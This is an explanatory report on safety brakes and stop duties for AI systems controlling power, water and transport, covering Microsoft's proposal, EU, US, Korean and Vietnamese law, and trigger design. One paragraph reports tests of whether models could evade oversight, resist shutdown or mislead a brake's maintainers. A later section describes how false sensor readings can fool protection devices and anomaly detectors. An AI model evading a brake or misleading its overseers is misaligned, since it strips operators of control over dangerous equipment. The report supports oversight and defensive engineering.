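# Safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure: design, human oversight and reliability

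## What a safety brake is and where AI controls infrastructure

A safety brake for an AI system detects when the AI is driving a physical process towards danger, takes control away from the AI, and brings the process to a safe state. The process might be a power grid, a water supply, a railway or a gas plant. Engineers have fitted automatic protections to machinery since the nineteenth century, and most of the ideas that follow come from their practice. The idea that governments should require a brake wherever an AI is in control is newer.

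Microsoft's May 2023 white paper *Governing AI* argues for that requirement by analogy with elevator brakes. In the 1850s, Elisha Otis found that people thought his elevators were too dangerous to ride. At the 1854 World's Fair in New York, he cut the cable of an elevator above a crowd, and a brake immediately caught the car. City building codes later required such brakes. The paper gives household circuit breakers, emergency brakes on school buses and collision-avoidance systems on airliners as similar examples.

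The comparison holds only partly, because stopping is not always safe. Passengers are safe in an elevator that stops between floors. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its collision-avoidance equipment warns the pilots, who fly the aircraft clear. A power grid is more like the airliner, because a city without electricity is not safe. Microsoft briefly allowed for this by writing that a brake might slow something down as well as halt it.

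Most AI systems inside a utility would need no brake under the proposal. The company gave office productivity tools and customer service agents as examples of low-risk uses. It suggested starting with systems that meet all four of these criteria: they make decisions or take actions that affect large networks, they process or direct physical inputs and outputs, they operate autonomously or semi-autonomously, and they carry a significant risk of large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm. "Semi-autonomously" is imprecise, and the company left regulators to decide whether it covers, for example, a program whose recommendations an operator approves 99% of the time.

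Microsoft then asked governments to take four steps:

1. Define the class of high-risk AI systems that need brakes.
2. Require developers to build the brakes in by design, so that a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences and can disengage if it behaves in unintended ways.
3. Make operators test and monitor these systems, in the setting where they will run, to show that people remain in control.
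4. Allow such systems to run only in licensed AI infrastructure, meaning data centres whose operators have built in a second point of intervention in case the brake in the application fails.

The licence in the fourth step would be open to a utility that runs its own computers as well as to large cloud companies.

Responsibility for building the brake shifted a little as the company repeated the idea. A month after the white paper Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, wrote of "fail-safe systems" that new laws would require operators to build. In September, Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, gave the building back to developers and made the companies that deploy the systems accountable for proving that they can work the brakes. (What legislators have enacted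 since is a matter for the next section.)

Where to put the brake is a harder problem. According to the white paper, the AI system itself should be able to detect trouble and disengage. Read literally, that puts the brake inside the system it is supposed to stop, so a fault that corrupts the system's commands could also corrupt its ability to detect that they are wrong. The second point of intervention helps because a data centre operator can cut off a model whose own brake has failed. But this only stops further commands, so a pump the model started keeps running, and a valve it opened stays open, until something else intervenes.

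One objection to the proposal is that a capable AI might work around its brake. Microsoft raised this objection itself in the Indian edition of *Governing AI* and responded with test results. The Alignment Research Center, an independent research group, had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could evade human oversight and resist shutdown, and had found that neither was capable enough. Those results applied to the models of early 2023, not to the far more capable models of late 2026, and Microsoft conceded that testing would have to continue. A stronger answer is to build the brake so that it takes no commands from any network the AI can reach. The AI then cannot reprogram it, however capable it is, though it might still mislead the people who maintain it.

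### The layers of a control system

An imaginary pumping station illustrates what "out of reach" means in practice. It pumps drinking water into a tank on a hill, and the water runs down from there to a town. Sensors measure the water level in the tank and the pressure in the main. The actuators, the devices that act on the water, are the pump motor and a few valves.

A local controller, usually a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller, sits between the sensor and the pump. It reads the tank level, compares it with a target value (the set point), and starts or stops the pump to close the gap, without anyone approving each command. The US standards institute NIST calls this cycle a control loop in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology, and says one cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

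The control room may be many miles away. Its software polls the station at fixed intervals (every 5 or 60 seconds in a NIST example), shows the readings on a screen and raises alarms. An operator there seldom runs the pump by hand. Instead, she changes the tank's target level, for example from three metres to four, and the local controller runs the pump to reach it.

The protection system is separate from the ordinary controls. In its full industrial form, the safety instrumented system, it has its own sensors, logic and means of acting on the process, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST explains that the two are separated because a failure of the ordinary controls should not disable the protection. Designers used to keep them physically apart with no connection, but some newer products let them exchange data, and each such link is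 a path along which a fault, an intruder or an AI's command might travel. Full safety instrumented systems are typical of chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants. At a pumping station, a pressure switch wired directly into the motor's power supply might do the same job.

AI can be used at nearly any of these layers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, together representing seven countries, list established and potential uses for each layer in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The table applies these uses to the pumping station.

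| Layer | At the pumping station | AI uses in CISA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Level and pressure sensors, pump motor, valves | A source of data for training models |
| Local controller | Starts and stops the pump to hold the tank level | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| Local supervision | Screens, alarms, new set points | Early detection of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
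| Site-wide supervision | Stored readings, maintenance planning | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| Business networks | Accounts, staffing, long-range planning | Language models and AI agents, often working on exported data |

Most of the uses in the right-hand column end with the AI sending a message to a person. According to CISA, AI in the operational layers is usually a predictive model, and language models are mostly used in the business layers.

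How much a brake has to do depends on what happens to the AI's output. Suppose an AI at the pumping station reports that a bearing is wearing out. It is only advising, and the worst it can do directly is mislead someone. If it proposes a pumping schedule that takes effect when the operator clicks "accept", it is an AI controller, a system whose outputs change the physical process, but a person must still approve each change. If the AI writes set points by itself, it is running closed-loop control, in which commands take effect without a person approving each one. (Control engineers, including those at NIST, use "closed loop" more broadly, for any controller that responds to feedback from its own output.) Even then, the local controller can reject a set point outside fixed limits. If the AI replaces the local controller and drives the motor directly, only the protection system can stop a bad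 command from bursting a main.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, draw the same distinction in terms of the human's role. A system with a human "in the loop" cannot proceed without approval, while one with a human "on the loop" proceeds by itself, though the human may interrupt. Their scheme also has a fully automated mode for tasks such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, where people are too slow to help, and a mode in which people set only the goals and limits. Closed-loop control in this scheme therefore ranges from an AI under constant watch to one that nobody is watching. The paper is conceptual and includes no measurements of these arrangements.

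Automatic controllers have long acted without approval, as the simple one at the pumping station does. Engineers can read the rule in a programmable logic controller and work out what it will do when the tank is full. A learned model is harder to predict because it has no such rule, and its accuracy can drift as the plant changes and the data stop resembling its training data. CISA lists both problems among the risks and advises caution with AI that exercises direct control, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it.

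### Trips, demands and safe states

The terms used to judge a brake and most of the reliability figures in later sections come from older automatic protection systems. Very few of either come from brakes on AI controllers.

A demand is an occasion on which the protection is needed, such as when a valve downstream of the pump slams shut while the motor is running and pressure in the main climbs towards bursting point. If the pressure switch then cuts the motor, the protection has tripped. If the switch has rusted in place and nothing happens, the result is a missed trip, which engineers call a failure on demand. If the switch has drifted out of adjustment and stops the pump when the pressure is normal, the result is a false trip, which engineers also call a spurious trip.

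Operators notice a false trip immediately, because the pump stops and someone has to drive out and restart it. A rusted switch can go unnoticed for years, since an idle protective device looks the same whether or not it works. Operators therefore deal with the consequences of every false trip but almost never those of a missed trip, which gives them a constant reason to set thresholds too loosely.

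A safe state is a condition in which a process can be left without causing harm. Turning off a pump is safe for the water main, but it is safe for the town only while the tank holds water, and perhaps for less time if there is a large fire. A designer who specifies "off" as the safe state is therefore assuming that someone will turn the pump back on in time.

Designers generally handle a fault in one of two ways. A fail-safe design stops the equipment. For instance, a pump motor's power switch may stay closed only while a small current holds it, so a broken wire or failed controller shuts the pump down without anyone having to decide. Otis's elevator brake is also fail-safe. A fail-operational design keeps the equipment running, typically by having a second controller or pump take over. It costs more and has more parts that can fail, but it may be the only option where stopping would do serious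 harm. NIST observes that systems whose failure would have a greater impact often need to continue through redundant controls or run in a degraded state.

A brake on an AI controller can be both fail-safe and fail-operational, because operators can stop the AI without stopping the process. A conventional protection system responds to high pressure by stopping the pump, regardless of who or what gave the command that raised it. A brake on the AI could act earlier and with less disruption. It would disconnect the AI at the first sign of odd behaviour, and the old programmable controller would keep filling the tank by its simple rule, so the town would still have water. CISA recommends a similar failsafe, which returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. This works only if the old controller is still in place and the staff still know how to run the station without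 the AI.

### Where AI controls equipment today

In his 2023 Senate testimony, Smith said that "relatively few" AI systems then had the kind of control that would call for a brake. Accounts from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this is still true in power grid management but has begun to change in process plants. These accounts come mostly from operators, suppliers and research institutes describing their own tools or industry. They are decent evidence of what companies have installed, but they don't reliably show how safely it runs.

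The clearest case of AI controlling infrastructure is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa has installed several AI agents that directly and autonomously control the removal of acid gases (Yokogawa, 2025).

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for a reward, in a simulator of the plant. Yokogawa then evaluated them and brought them into service in three phases, connecting them to the plant's existing control system so as to use the safety functions already there. This is the layered arrangement of the pumping station on a larger scale, with a learned controller working above protections that engineers designed before it arrived. The supplier reported early savings of 10 to 15 percent in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, along with about 5 percent in power and far fewer manual interventions by operators. It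 published no count of trips. The fall in manual interventions is hard to interpret without one, since operators intervene less when a controller is doing well and also when they have stopped checking it. (Google's cooling controller for data centres, an older example of direct control, comes up later with the backup controllers.)

On the power grid, AI is mostly used to forecast and advise. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, manages about 90 percent of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers, the other flags anomalies in market prices, and neither operates equipment. ERCOT sees promise in language models as supporting tools under expert oversight, but considers them too unreliable for critical applications, partly because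 they are not built around the physics of the grid.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory survey of AI in power transmission and distribution, found the same pattern more widely. Utilities use AI to detect faults and to predict loads and equipment failures, but remain cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation. California's grid operator, for example, is piloting an assistant that helps staff work through equipment outage reports, which they have done by hand, often under time pressure. Control rooms may soon have help with alarms too. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, has made a tool available for testing that ranks alarms by urgency and answers plain-English questions about them (EPRI, 2026). A wrong answer from either tool changes nothing on the grid unless an operator acts on it.

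Stewart and colleagues cite one "closed-loop" success, at the utility Entergy Louisiana, with a reported 536 outages prevented. They describe what the AI does there in two different ways. They first say it predicts which transformers are near failure so that the company can replace them, which is forecasting. They later say it prevents outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults, which would be control. The outage count does not distinguish between the two, so it is unclear from this case whether an AI is switching power lines in Louisiana without a person's approval.

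AI may first take direct control of the grid at its edges, far from any control room. The meter company Itron is adding processors that can run AI models to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, and Stewart and colleagues list voltage optimisation as a potential application. One meter misjudging the voltage matters little, but the same error in a million meters running the same model would meet Microsoft's criterion of large-scale harm, even though no single meter looks like critical infrastructure.

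For water, Sharma and Pursiainen describe robots that crawl, fly or swim through pipes and other structures to inspect them, but do not operate the pumps or valves. Sharma and Pursiainen did not set out to count deployments, so their paper is not evidence that closed-loop AI control of a water supply is absent or rare.

Transport is different because the AI controller is often on board the machine it controls. Sharma and Pursiainen include autonomous vehicles and ships among the systems now entering the sector. A driverless vehicle is a closed-loop controller because no person approves each steering action. The obvious safe state for a car is a standstill, as it was for Otis's elevator, unless the car is on a level crossing or blocking a fire station.

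## What laws and official guidance require

In 2023 Microsoft asked governments to make safety brakes compulsory for AI that controls infrastructure. By December 2026 several legislatures had addressed how to stop AI, usually by requiring a button that a person can press or by letting an authority order a suspension. Neither measure is a complete safety brake, because neither detects danger by itself. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the most detailed duties, but those that would bind an electricity or water company do not apply yet.

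### Does the EU's AI Act cover an AI controller?

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers AI systems that suppliers intend as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A forecasting tool is not high-risk just because a water company uses it. Its classification under point 2 depends on how "safety component" is defined.

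The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14) of the AI Act in July 2026. A component can now qualify if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It can also qualify if a malfunction would endanger people or property, whatever the component is for.

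An AI protection device easily qualifies as a safety component because of its purpose. At the imaginary pumping station, the device would be a model that monitors the pressure in the main and shuts off the motor before a pipe bursts. Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component.

An AI controller is harder to classify because its purpose is to fill the tank, not to protect anyone. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A fire alarm fits this description. Read literally, the description excludes an AI that runs the pumps, because the station cannot function without something running them. On that reading, the Act would regulate an AI that guards against excess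 pressure but not an AI controller that causes it.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) support the same interpretation. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads them as requiring that the AI directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes functions that only inform or optimise. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that tools used solely for cybersecurity are also excluded. But the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also published them in May 2026, two months before the definition changed.

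The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act, which contains a broad exclusion and an exception to it. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if its users rely on it solely for non-safety aspects of things like automation, efficiency or performance optimisation. The makers of most AI controllers on the market could claim that their products fit that description. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. This exception is in an article, while the awkward phrase about functioning is only in a recital, and EU courts do not let a recital override an article. A dangerous AI controller is therefore probably covered, though only a ruling would make that certain.

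Suppose the AI at the pumping station only chooses set points, to pump when electricity is cheap. The local controller rejects any set point outside fixed limits, and a hard-wired pressure switch protects the main. A failure of the AI would waste money but would hardly endanger anyone, so the supplier has a good argument that the system is not high-risk. If the AI instead replaces the local controller and drives the motor itself, a failure could burst the main or empty the tank during a fire, and Article 6(1b) seems to apply.

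A utility that fits a good independent brake makes its AI less dangerous, and may thereby take that AI out of the rules that require a way to stop it. One can defend this on the ground that the danger has fallen. But the classification would then depend on a pressure switch that the AI's supplier did not install and that somebody at the utility may later remove.

Suppliers also do much of the classifying themselves. They determine the system's intended purpose, and even if the system is on the Annex III list, they may conclude under Article 6(3) that it poses no significant risk. They must document that conclusion before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see the documentation.

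### The stop button and the duty to suspend

For a high-risk system, the Act divides the duties between the "provider", normally the AI's supplier, and the "deployer", here the utility.

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the Act, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it intervene or interrupt it, for example with a "stop" button or a similar control that halts it in a safe state. The provider must also describe the oversight measures in its technical documentation and in the instructions for use. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

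This is an override rather than a safety brake, because nothing happens until a person decides to act. Sharma and Pursiainen observe that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. An AI that balances electrical loads within milliseconds could therefore be lawful, even though an operator could not press its stop button in time to prevent damage. The Act comes closer to a safety brake where it calls, if relevant, for built-in operational limits that the AI cannot override. A fixed cap on the set points at the pumping station would be one such limit.

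The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act neither defines a "safe state" nor explains how to reach one. The wording also concerns the state of the AI system, not the state of the water supply. An AI system that halts properly might therefore satisfy Article 14 even if a pump it started keeps running and floods a street. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one way a provider may make a system robust.

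Article 26(5) requires the utility to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the utility has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

Perez objects that this trigger lets the company that must stop using the system decide whether there is reason to stop. He adds that the deployer cannot find the risks independently, because the provider writes the instructions and the deployer cannot inspect the model. This criticism is strong for a chatbot but weaker for a water company, which can tell from its own level sensors and pressure gauges that a tank is overflowing, without knowing anything about the model. However, the company cannot easily detect that a model has become unreliable before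 it makes an error, which is when suspending it would help most.

The larger gap in Article 26(5) is that it does not require a utility to keep a working backup for the AI. A water company without one can obey the duty to stop using the AI only by cutting off the water.

The provider must report serious incidents to the authority, generally within 15 days, but within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Perez notes that the Act sets the order in which the parties inform each other but does not require any of them to confirm that the AI has stopped running.

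### When the EU duties begin, and why transport is different

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Legislators said the delay was needed because the technical standards that would show suppliers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would check them. As of December 2026, the Act therefore does not yet require electricity or water companies in the EU to suspend a risky AI system, or suppliers to provide a stop button.

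Many existing systems will be exempt even after that. Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service on the starting date, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the individual unit, so a supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a controller in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without adding a stop button. The new provisions do not settle whether retraining the controller on new plant data would count as a significant design change.

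The rules are stricter for systems intended for public authorities, because the providers and deployers of these systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city-owned waterworks might count as a public authority even though a privately owned one does not.

Annex III does not list rail or aviation, but an AI system in a train or an aircraft can still be high-risk as part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, as McCann FitzGerald mentions. For most transport products, however, this classification has little direct effect. Section B of Annex I lists the laws that cover them, including those on civil aviation, rail systems and motor vehicles, and products under these laws are largely exempt from the Act's own requirements. The Act's classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some amendments to the transport laws still apply. The stop button and the duty to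 suspend do not apply directly.

Instead, the European Union expects the transport laws to adopt requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act "in due course". That range includes Article 14, so trains and aircraft should eventually get some counterpart of the stop button, but it does not include Article 26(5). Driverless cars and traffic lights will have different rules on stopping, because driverless cars are also in Section B, whereas AI that manages road traffic as a safety component, for example by preventing conflicting green lights, comes under Annex III.

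### How Montana's shutdown duty disappeared

In the United States, Montana came close to enacting a real duty to be able to remove an AI from infrastructure. The bill was an unlikely place for one. Senator Daniel Zolnikov's Right to Compute Act was mainly meant to restrict the government, by making it hard for state and local authorities to limit people's lawful use of computers. But the version he introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), also had a section headed "shutdown". Where an AI system controlled a critical infrastructure facility, wholly or partly, the company using the AI would have had to:

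- be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time;
- consider, when carrying out a full shutdown, what disruption to infrastructure might follow;
- adopt a risk management policy, review it every year and test it, with a fallback mechanism and a plan for continuing operations without the AI.

The last of these fills the gap in the EU's duty to suspend, because it requires a utility to be able to keep operating when the AI is removed, and to test this. The requirement to return to "human control" was less well thought out, since people cannot balance a grid by hand second by second. A conventional automatic controller would be the sensible replacement, and the bill's wording on fallbacks allowed one.

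Governor Greg Gianforte signed a much weaker version on 16 April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the company must develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The duty to be able to disable the AI is gone. So are the fallback, the yearly review and the test. The company writes the policy "after deploying the system", with no deadline, and the act names no penalty and no agency to check the result. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. (The act also refers companies to an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard for AI, presumably a slip for 42001.)

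Legislators also narrowed the range of AI systems covered. The introduced bill applied to any machine-learning system in control of a facility, but the enacted law applies only to "critical" AI, meaning a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) notes that existing state law lists 22 categories of critical infrastructure facility, including power plants and water systems, but that the act never defines a consequential decision. In other states' AI bills, the phrase usually refers to decisions about a person's job, loan or housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, an AI that operates sluice gates might never make a consequential decision.

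A less conspicuous amendment may make it harder to require a shutdown capability later. The act lets government restrict computing only for a "compelling" interest, and gives examples. In the introduced bill, one example was ensuring that an AI-controlled facility could be shut down and returned to human control. The enacted law replaced this with ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a state agency or a county could still argue that its interest in requiring a shutdown capability was compelling, but the statute would not list that interest as an example.

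MultiState found two measures similar to the Montana act in the 2025 legislative sessions, but neither restored the duty. Arizona's new law only stops local governments from restricting the use of computing power at home. New Hampshire was considering a constitutional amendment, which had made less progress. Perez finds that state laws on AI in general impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but do not grant powers to interrupt a system in operation. California's governor had already vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of large models to be able to shut them down.

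### Korea and Vietnam

South Korea legislated for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information technology in June 2020, three years before Microsoft's white paper. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, user or service provider to activate the shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

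The science minister may publish minimum protection measures, including the emergency shutdown, but may only recommend that companies adopt them. The weakness is that a company must activate a shutdown function on request but does not have to build one. Perez also doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated organisation supports it.

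For a power grid, the "good cause" exception may be the most important part of the article. An operator might refuse to disconnect an AI if doing so would black out a hospital, and Article 60 leaves unclear whether that counts as good cause. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not change this. It lets the minister, after an investigation, order a company to stop violating the law, and it provides money for research into how to implement the emergency shutdown. The research funding suggests that the shutdown provision had not led to a working shutdown after six years in law.

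When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires the AI system's developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system promptly and to notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension when necessary. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help resolve it.

The EU gives the duty to suspend to the utility, while Vietnam gives it to the supplier. The utility knows its pumps and can judge whether it is safe to lose the AI at that moment, but the supplier is better placed to tell whether the same fault affects other waterworks. A supplier who suspends a model remotely without checking what it controls could cause the accident that the rule is meant to prevent. Vietnam's law requires deployers to coordinate with the supplier, but the translated text does not specify who decides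 when they disagree.

An incident is also a late trigger, because a brake should already have tripped by the time a utility has a serious one to report. Vietnam's rules for older systems are better in this respect. Operators of AI that was already running in March 2026 have 12 months to comply with the law, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authority can have a system suspended as soon as it determines there is a risk of serious harm.

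### Seven binding provisions out of forty

Perez looked for stop provisions in forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. He counted a provision if it gave an authority the power to order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required a system to be built so that it could halt. Only seven of the forty had a binding stop provision.

Of those seven, only the EU's AI Act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's AI law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four, which are Korea's newer AI law, two Chinese measures and a California law on labelling AI-generated content, apply to the service or the licence. China's measures, for example, let regulators suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct violations. None of the forty instruments sets out the order of steps for stopping a system or the conditions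 for restarting it, both of which are very important to power station operators.

The headline figure slightly understates what the law requires, because thirteen of the forty entries are American state laws on companion chatbots, where nobody would expect a shutdown duty for infrastructure. Perez's summary chart counts those thirteen as one entry, which gives seven out of 28. Another nine entries are technical standards or company commitments, most of which cannot bind outsiders. The most reliable finding is that only three of the laws apply to a system that is already running.

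The survey also has a boundary that matters for infrastructure. Perez left out laws that regulate an existing activity into which AI has since arrived, such as vehicle codes. On that principle, rules on chemical plants and power stations are outside the count even if they require an emergency shutdown. (Montana's act is not among the forty either, but it would not have changed the seven.)

### What the voluntary guidance adds

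Official guidance is voluntary, but it describes something closer to a real brake. In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and their partners recommended a failsafe that improves on the EU's stop button in one respect. Their guidance specifies that conventional automation or manual control should take over when the AI is stopped.

NIST has covered other parts of the problem in separate documents. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI, calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system. A utility that followed both this and NIST's advice on separate protection would have a way to disconnect its AI and a protection system that still worked if the AI misbehaved, but it would have to put the two together itself.

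International standards bodies have gone into more engineering detail. Sharma and Pursiainen describe two documents from 2024. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety-related functions, including the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls, as with the pressure switch at the pumping station. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify beforehand that they will be able to. Neither is binding, but engineers need this kind of detail before they can build anything from a legal phrase like "halt in a safe state".

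Guidance can acquire some legal force when a statute refers to it. Montana's companies must consider a recognised framework, and the act names NIST's first. Legislators deleted the capability to disable the AI from the bill, but it is still an item in NIST's framework, which a company has to consider and may then reject.

### Do AI-specific rules add anything?

Rules already require many dangerous plants to be able to shut down in an emergency, regardless of who or what controls them. If those rules are good enough, a separate requirement for AI would only add paperwork.

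The 1992 process safety management standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is a good test of this argument. It applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical, for example 1,500 pounds of chlorine. The company must have written procedures stating when an emergency shutdown is required, and must make qualified operators responsible for it. It must also inspect and test its emergency shutdown systems and have procedures for restarting after an emergency shutdown. Perez found no requirement for restart procedures in any of the forty AI instruments.

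The standard also covers the introduction of an AI controller, although it doesn't mention AI. If a refinery wants to replace a conventional controller with one based on machine learning, that counts as a change in technology. Before making the change, the company must examine its effect on safety, revise operating procedures where necessary and train the people affected. A conscientious company would also ask at that point what happens when the model is wrong. On paper, the refinery therefore has a stronger duty to stop than the EU will impose on a waterworks in December 2027.

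EU legislators accepted part of this argument in 2026. They moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, alongside aircraft and trains, because the AI Act and the EU's machinery law might overlap. The machinery law already requires emergency stops, but legislators still told the Commission to add AI requirements to it, to apply by 2 August 2028. The EU's stated reasons for having AI rules include unpredictable model behaviour and vulnerability to attack, which an ordinary emergency stop does not reduce.

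Process-safety law alone does not cover all critical infrastructure. OSHA's standard may apply to a waterworks that stores a large amount of chlorine, but it does not apply to a pumping station that holds only water or to a grid control room. Electricity and water have their own safety and reliability rules, and a good rule for refineries is not evidence that the rule for pumping stations is good.

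OSHA's standard is about shutting down the process, which is usually the right thing to do for a reactor full of hot solvent. It does not require that a plant be able to disconnect its AI and keep running. That omission is tolerable in a refinery, because an idle refinery loses money but seldom endangers anyone. An AI-specific rule would add most for water supplies and grids, which have to keep running, by requiring utilities to keep a working replacement for the AI and to prove by testing that it can take over. Of the laws and bills described above, only Montana's explicitly included such a requirement, and the legislature later removed it by amendment.

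## Deciding when to stop: triggers and false alarms

Unlike a stop button, a safety brake has to detect danger by itself. It therefore needs a trigger, which is a measurement plus a rule for when the measurement is bad enough to trip the brake. Engineers can choose from five main kinds of trigger, each of which misses some dangers.

### Five kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed limit on a physical quantity. At the imaginary pumping station, the pressure switch cuts the motor when pressure in the main passes, say, 8 bar. It needs only one sensor, and it trips regardless of what caused the rise. But it can't detect dangers that don't raise the pressure, such as an AI letting the tank run dry overnight. It also depends on accurate readings. *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) describes a laboratory substation where researchers fed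 false current readings to a protection device. The device calculated a current more than 60 times the normal value and set off its overcurrent protection, although there was no fault.

A rate-of-change limit trips the brake when a quantity changes too fast. If the pressure normally changes by less than 0.1 bar a second, a jump of 2 bar in one second suggests that a valve has slammed shut, and the brake can cut the motor at 6 bar instead of at 8. The limit misses slow changes, so an AI that raised the pressure by 0.01 bar a minute could take it from 5 bar to 8 in five hours without tripping the brake. Sensor noise can also cause false alarms. If a sensor flickers by 0.2 bar between readings a tenth of a second apart, the brake calculates a change of 2 bar a second and trips.

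A watchdog timer trips when a regular signal stops. For example, the AI might have to send a pulse every second, and the timer would disconnect it after three seconds without one. Power engineers already use signals of this kind. *FDIFormer* (2026) describes a digital substation where protection devices broadcast messages at a set "heartbeat" interval and send extra ones whenever something changes state.

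A watchdog is good at catching a crashed program or a cut cable, but a pulse that arrives on time doesn't show that the AI's commands are sensible. If a separate routine generates the pulse, the part that makes decisions can freeze while the pulse continues. Designers can reduce this risk by sending a pulse only after the AI completes a control calculation. The watchdog will still miss a calculation that finishes on time with the wrong answer. A congested network can also cause a false trip by delaying a working AI's pulse for too long.

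Checking commands against a model of the process comes closer to judging the AI's decisions. The model uses current readings to predict what a proposed command will do. If the AI proposes running the pump for four hours and the model predicts that the tank will overflow after three, the brake can reject the command before the pump starts. A related check trips when the plant's actual behaviour differs too much from the model's prediction. Engineers can write the model from physics or derive it from data, as *SRLR* (2025) does by recovering a programmable controller's logic from its recorded behaviour.

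Both the model and the readings that go into it have to be right. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026) simulated false readings on standard test grids with 14 to 118 buses, the junctions where power lines meet. The readings stayed consistent with the physics of the grid, so they did not deviate enough to stand out. A similar failure can happen at the pumping station without an attacker. If the tank's level sensor sticks at half full, the AI and the model start from the same wrong level, and the model approves a command that floods the hillside.

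The last kind of trigger detects unfamiliar inputs. A detector trains on records of normal operation, then scores each new set of readings by how much it differs from them. This suits a learned AI controller, because the detector might disconnect it in a record heatwave, before it has made any mistake. But unfamiliar readings are often harmless, such as when a new housing estate changes the pattern of demand or a replacement sensor reads slightly higher than the old one. The AI can also make a terrible decision when its inputs are familiar. And if the records of normal operation contain faults that nobody spotted, the detector learns to accept those faults. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors on this problem.

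A utility could fit all five. Each would catch some problems the others miss, but each would also add its own false trips unless the designer requires several sensors or triggers to agree. This method is called voting and is discussed under redundancy.

### Where to set the threshold

Every one of these triggers has a threshold, even if it is only the number of seconds a watchdog waits for a signal before it trips. The threshold is hard to choose when safe and dangerous readings overlap, as they do at the pumping station. A harmless surge on a busy morning might briefly reach 7.5 bar, while a blockage that will eventually burst an old pipe might hold the pressure at 7 bar. If the trigger uses pressure alone, any limit low enough to catch the blockage, such as 6.8 bar, will also trip on the surge, and any limit high enough to ignore the surge, such as 7.8 bar, will miss the blockage.

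The designer of a learned detector often chooses its false-alarm rate directly. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a detector for industrial control systems, sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on normal data, so one normal sample in a hundred scores above it. Raising the threshold to the 99.9th percentile would cut false alarms tenfold if future operation resembles the past, but the detector would then miss any danger whose score falls between the two thresholds.

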